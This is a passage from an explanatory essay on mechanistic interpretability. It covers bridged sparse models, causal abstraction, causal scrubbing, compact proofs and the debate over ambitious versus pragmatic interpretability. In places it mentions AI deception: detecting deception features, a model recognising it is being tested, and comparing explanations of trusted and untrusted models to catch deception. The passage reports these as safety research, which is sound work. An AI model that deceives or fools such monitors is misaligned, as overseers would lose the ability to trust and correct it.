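The true share could be higher, because the rules refer only to nearby tokens. A weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail even if its role were clear. Among weights with large effects on the loss, about a quarter passed. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. They don't describe what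 later layers do with the neuron's output.

The low rates for dense models are weaker evidence that those models cannot be understood, because removing one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which leaves little for a rule to explain. Larger pieces of the weight matrices, such as those from parameter decomposition, may be better units for dense models.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

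Because sparse models take a lot of compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

Training penalises errors in both translations. It also rewards hybrid models for matching the dense model's predictions. Each hybrid starts in one model and switches to the other only once, through a bridge, so training covers only a few of the 256 possible combinations of sparse and dense blocks in an eight-block network.

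The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They changed its value from double to single and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

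These experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model's output. They don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because two models can share a direction for quotation marks and use it differently. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and suggest training sparse models to match a large model only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

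### Named concepts in several layers

The energy penalty and sparse weights don't assign concepts to neurons in advance, so someone still has to work out what each neuron represents. Concept whitening does assign them, but Chen and colleagues altered only one layer in each network. Whitening several layers together would require a suitable list of concepts at each depth. The alignments can also interfere with each other, because rotating a lower layer's axes changes the input to every layer above it, including the next whitened one. A built-in concept layer in a language model, like a bottleneck in an image classifier, leaves the other layers unconstrained.

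In 2023, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman proposed codebook features, a way to fine-tune an existing network that constrains many layers without labels. Each treated layer replaces its activations with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list called a codebook. Each code is either included or left out, so its strength carries no information, unlike the three-level node in the bracket circuit. The researchers applied the method to language models with up to 410 million weights and reported only a modest loss of performance. They found codes for concepts such as months of the year, and activating a code could steer the text towards its topic. These examples show that some codes are meaningful, but they don't establish what share of each layer's codebook a person could name.

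## How would we know that an account of the whole network is right?

A correct account of a whole network should cover every layer and every kind of component, including attention and embeddings, and leave little unexplained. Its explanations of separate parts should combine into an explanation of the whole. It should also predict how the network behaves on new data and how it responds when researchers alter its activations, and it should be short enough for people to use. Researchers can measure all of these properties, at least roughly, but an account can do well on any one of them and still be wrong.

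### Coverage and the unexplained remainder

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of the network that an account includes, but that share depends on whether one counts matrices or weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of the 25 weight matrices in a four-layer language model, or 96%. The matrix they left out, the embedding table, is so large that their account covers only 42% of the weights. Even full coverage wouldn't guarantee an explanation because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, treating the whole network as a single component would cover every weight without explaining anything.

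The remainder is whatever the account leaves out, and it is naturally measured by how much the loss rises when the network runs without it. Like the completeness score, this measure barely reflects rare behaviour. Suppose the account leaves out something the network does on one token in 100,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 as a result. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005. An account could therefore have a tiny remainder and still miss the behaviour someone most wants to rule out.

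Relabelling can also make a remainder disappear. The lookup-table decomposition described earlier has a separate component for each training input, and these components need not add up to the network's weights. But one can define the difference as one more component and mark it unimportant on every input, which makes the remainder exactly zero.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Consider a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One neuron computes $a+b$, and the next layer adds $c$. Suppose someone claims instead that the neuron computes $b+c$ and the next layer adds $a$. This account gives the same output as the network on all 1,000 possible inputs, so comparing outputs cannot reveal the mistake.

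We can test the proposed account by changing the neuron's value. If we run the network on the digits 4, 5 and 7, the neuron's value is 9. If we then run it on 1, 2 and 3 but set the neuron to 9, the network outputs $9+3=12$. Under the proposed account, the neuron's value on the first input would have been $5+7=12$, so the second run should output $1+12=13$.

The proposed account matches 100% of ordinary outputs. For randomly chosen pairs of inputs, however, it matches the output after a swap only if $a-c$ is the same for both inputs, which happens 6.7% of the time.

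### Causal abstraction

Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. It is the main test in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for reverse-engineering networks.

An analyst first writes down a simple model with named variables, such as $v = a+b$, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The analyst then picks two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and runs the network on $x$ with that part's activations taken from $x'$. The simple model undergoes the same swap, with the value of $v$ taken from $x'$. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

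$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,N(x;\; z \leftarrow z(x')) = H(x;\; v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $H$ is the simple model, and $z$ is the part of the network matched to $v$. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means that $H$ is an exact abstraction of $N$, and a lower accuracy measures how closely $H$ approximates $N$.

The main weakness is that the analyst has to choose which part of the network to match with each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong matches can miss a real causal structure. One response is to search for the match automatically. *Causal Abstraction* allows a variable to be spread over several neurons. The analyst then transforms the activations into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and transforms them back. *Certified Interventional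 Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits Wu and co-workers with showing in 2023 that such a search makes the method practical for large language models.

But the freedom to choose coordinates can let a wrong account pass. Suppose the adding network has an earlier layer that only stores the three digits in separate neurons. The direction halfway between the axes for $a$ and $b$ carries the value of $a+b$. If we swap the activation along that direction and leave the perpendicular directions alone, the network outputs $a'+b'+c$, as if the layer had already computed $a+b$. The direction halfway between the axes for $b$ and $c$ works equally well for the rival account, so both accounts score 100% even though the layer has not added anything.

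The choice of test data matters too. If the third digit always equalled the first, $a+b$ and $b+c$ would be the same number, and the wrong account would score 100% even at the neuron that computes $a+b$. Data in which the digits varied independently would expose the error. An account therefore needs testing on data that breaks the patterns in the original set, as well as on new examples of the same kind.

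### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions often test one variable at a time. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

For example, suppose a network receives three numbers. In the proposed explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either is. Part C and the third number don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. We can replace C's activation with its value on any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing random replacements at every step. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

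Unlike causal abstraction, this test never compares the network's output with the explanation's predictions. It measures how much of the network's performance survives, usually as

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the loss when the correct labels are shuffled.

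Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. A third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. The explanation preserved 88% of performance when they also specified how the first two heads make their check, 84% when they specified the third head's method instead, and 72% when they specified both. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so a small mistake in any part of the explanation could affect the result in many places.

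The method can also show where an explanation needs work. The researchers' first, simple account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated sequences preserved only 35% of performance. When they allowed information to travel along several more paths, it preserved 86%.

These percentages are hard to interpret. One of the researchers wrote a few months later that they had been wrong to think they understood them. An explanation that preserves 72% of performance could be mostly right with some details missing, or too incomplete to be useful.

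Even a score of 100% would not prove that an explanation is complete. Suppose one circuit predicts a repeated name, and a second inhibits the first when repetition would be wrong. If repetition is always right in the test data, the second circuit only lowers performance there. Leaving it out of the explanation might raise the score by 10 percentage points and hide a 10-point loss from another omission. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add the details that change the result most to the explanation. The method also cannot detect the mistake in the adding network if $a$ always equals $c$, because two features that always occur together allow the same replacements.

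### Compact proofs

Both methods test a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove that its accuracy cannot fall below a certain level.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number $b$ from the network's weights, and the argument shows that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the program assumes the worst case. A good explanation leaves less unspecified, so it should give a higher $b$, a shorter calculation, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the explanation can come from any other method.

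The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP blocks, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Inspection showed that the networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied whatever they attended to. The table shows three of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, with the guarantee each gave, averaged over all the networks.

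| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying as separate parts | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof checks all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy without explaining anything, so a high guarantee alone is not evidence of understanding. The second relies on how a single attention layer mixes information. If the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. This reduces the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

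The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The guarantee drops because the program has to use the worst case for everything this approximation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks that the approximation fitted better. This supports using the guarantee as a measure of faithfulness.

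The main difficulty is that worst-case errors accumulate. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, and a simple approximation of their product works well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

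A deep network could make this much worse. Suppose each of 20 layers can triple an error in its most sensitive direction but usually leaves errors about the same size. If we assume the worst at every layer, the first error could grow by a factor of 3.5 billion. To prove a better bound, we would have to explain why the errors don't keep landing in the most sensitive directions. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

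### Do explanations of parts combine?

Explaining a whole network one input at a time only works if the explanations fit together. Let $S_1$ be the set of parts that matter for input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the network still works on both inputs when it keeps the parts in either set:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

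The KL divergence between the outputs on the two sides measures how well this holds.

Removing all the unimportant parts together does not test this requirement, because that test runs $x_1$ with only $S_1$ in place and $x_2$ with only $S_2$. In the lookup-table decomposition, for example, the component for $x_1$ might give the right token a score of 2. The component for $x_2$ is always absent when the test runs $x_1$, so the test does not limit what that component would do on $x_1$. If it subtracts 5, each explanation still passes on its own, but the two fail together because the score falls to $-3$ when both components are in place.

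A decomposition that works under every combination of removals cannot have this problem, because $S_1 \cup S_2$ is one of the combinations. With $n$ unimportant parts, there are $2^n$ ways to keep or remove them, and removing them all at once tests only one of these. The decomposition of the four-layer model withstood a short search for harmful combinations but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether it is robust enough for its explanations to combine.

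An account that marks nearly every part as important passes even the strictest version of the test, because those parts make up almost the whole network. Combining many sparse explanations gradually has the same effect. If the explanation for each token used a random 2% of the parts, the explanations for 100 tokens would together use about 87% of them. Passing the test is therefore most informative when the combined set of parts is still a small fraction of the network.

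### How short does the account have to be?

We can measure an account's length by counting the bits needed to write it down. In the four-layer model, it takes about 13 bits to identify one of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use. Listing the 205 that matter at an average token therefore takes at most about 2,700 bits.

However, the list doesn't show what the pieces do or how they interact, and 205 pieces form 20,910 pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of weights is only a stand-in for the short description of the computation that they want.

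A description can also be short, complete and useless. The program that trained one of the networks in the proof experiments and its random seed should in principle reproduce every weight exactly. But someone could read the whole program without learning that the network attends more to larger numbers. So it makes sense to measure an account's length and also test what people can do with it. For example, Gao and colleagues used their description of a bracket-matching circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists, and it did.

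### Is a complete account worth pursuing?

The case for understanding a network completely rests partly on the limits of behavioural tests. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that when several hypotheses fit a network's behaviour, knowing its mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A complete list of a network's features might also allow researchers to rule out dangerous ones, such as features for deceiving people. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius Discuss Interpretability*, Charbel objects that this procedure is poorly specified and that similar efforts with vision models did not quite work, though he revised his view slightly after an early sparse autoencoder paper. Current dictionaries are also missing features, and an incomplete list cannot show that a feature is absent from the network.

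Another argument is that people could repair networks they understood. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, compares this to debugging software, where a programmer traces a fault to its cause and changes only the relevant code. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at Goodfire, add that explanations built from substitutes such as transcoders are hard to translate into changes to the original weights. There is little evidence so far that understanding leads to better edits. In a test by Bushnaq and colleagues, conventional fine-tuning with enough examples did better than editing by hand.

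Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped for full reverse engineering but changed his mind. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued for partial understanding as a supplement to other safety methods. The interview's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help.

If the two figures are independent, the chance of detecting a given concept at a given moment is 81%. Suppose a harmful plan involves five concepts, each detected independently. The chance of detecting at least one is above 99.9%, but the chance of detecting all five is only 35%. The method might therefore be good enough to raise an alarm, but not to explain the plan. Even the alarm would be unreliable if the method tended to miss related concepts together.

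In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and using complex ones only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. Steering the model with simple changes to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

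A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the uses of major discoveries are almost impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, for instance, could not have planned their work around the later benefits of mechanics and evolution. The Google DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven research, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task to check the results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to measuring success by a downstream metric when the original aim was understanding.

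Unlike the tests of faithfulness described above, proxy tasks can show that an explanation has no practical use. But their results also depend on the choice of data. A method can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason, just as the wrong account of the adding network passes when the first and third digits are always equal.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, went further than Nanda. He later wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which led his group to stop working on interpretability within months. He believes that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and doubts that anyone will. A commenter pointed out that other researchers have used causal scrubbing with some success on tiny models, including one that does modular arithmetic. That is a fair defence of the test, but it does not answer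 his doubt about larger models. A sceptic in *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?* similarly objects that existing explanations account for too little of a model's performance, but found the early results from sparse dictionaries mildly encouraging.

### What if no short description exists?

Redwood Research warns that much of what a powerful AI system does may be irreducibly complex, in which case nobody could write an explanation that people would understand. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of that detail, and that no person can hold it all in their head.

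Stanford University's *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to expect better experiments, since researchers can record every activation and repeat any run exactly, but it doesn't show that a short description of the network exists. A table of a million random digits is also closed, deterministic and made by people, but no description of its contents is much shorter than the table.

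However, a useful account may not need to include every detail. Suppose a network has memorised 100,000 birthdays. No summary can replace the list of dates, but a short description might still explain how the network recognises a name and retrieves the date. The account could then leave the dates in the weights for anyone who needs to look one up. The comment on the detail of the world suggests a similar compromise, in which a person need not know everything about a system but could answer any specific question about it given enough time.

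Bushnaq and colleagues propose descriptions with adjustable detail. A short version would include only the pieces with the largest effects, and longer versions would add more until they reproduced the network's full performance. The short version might be enough to explain a common mistake, but it could not rule out a rare behaviour that depends on pieces it leaves out.

Redwood Research also considers explanations that no person would read. For example, a program might search for explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one take similar actions, then use differences between those explanations to detect deception. These explanations would not need to be short, but the automatic tests would have to be much harder to fool, because nobody could read an explanation and notice that it made no sense.
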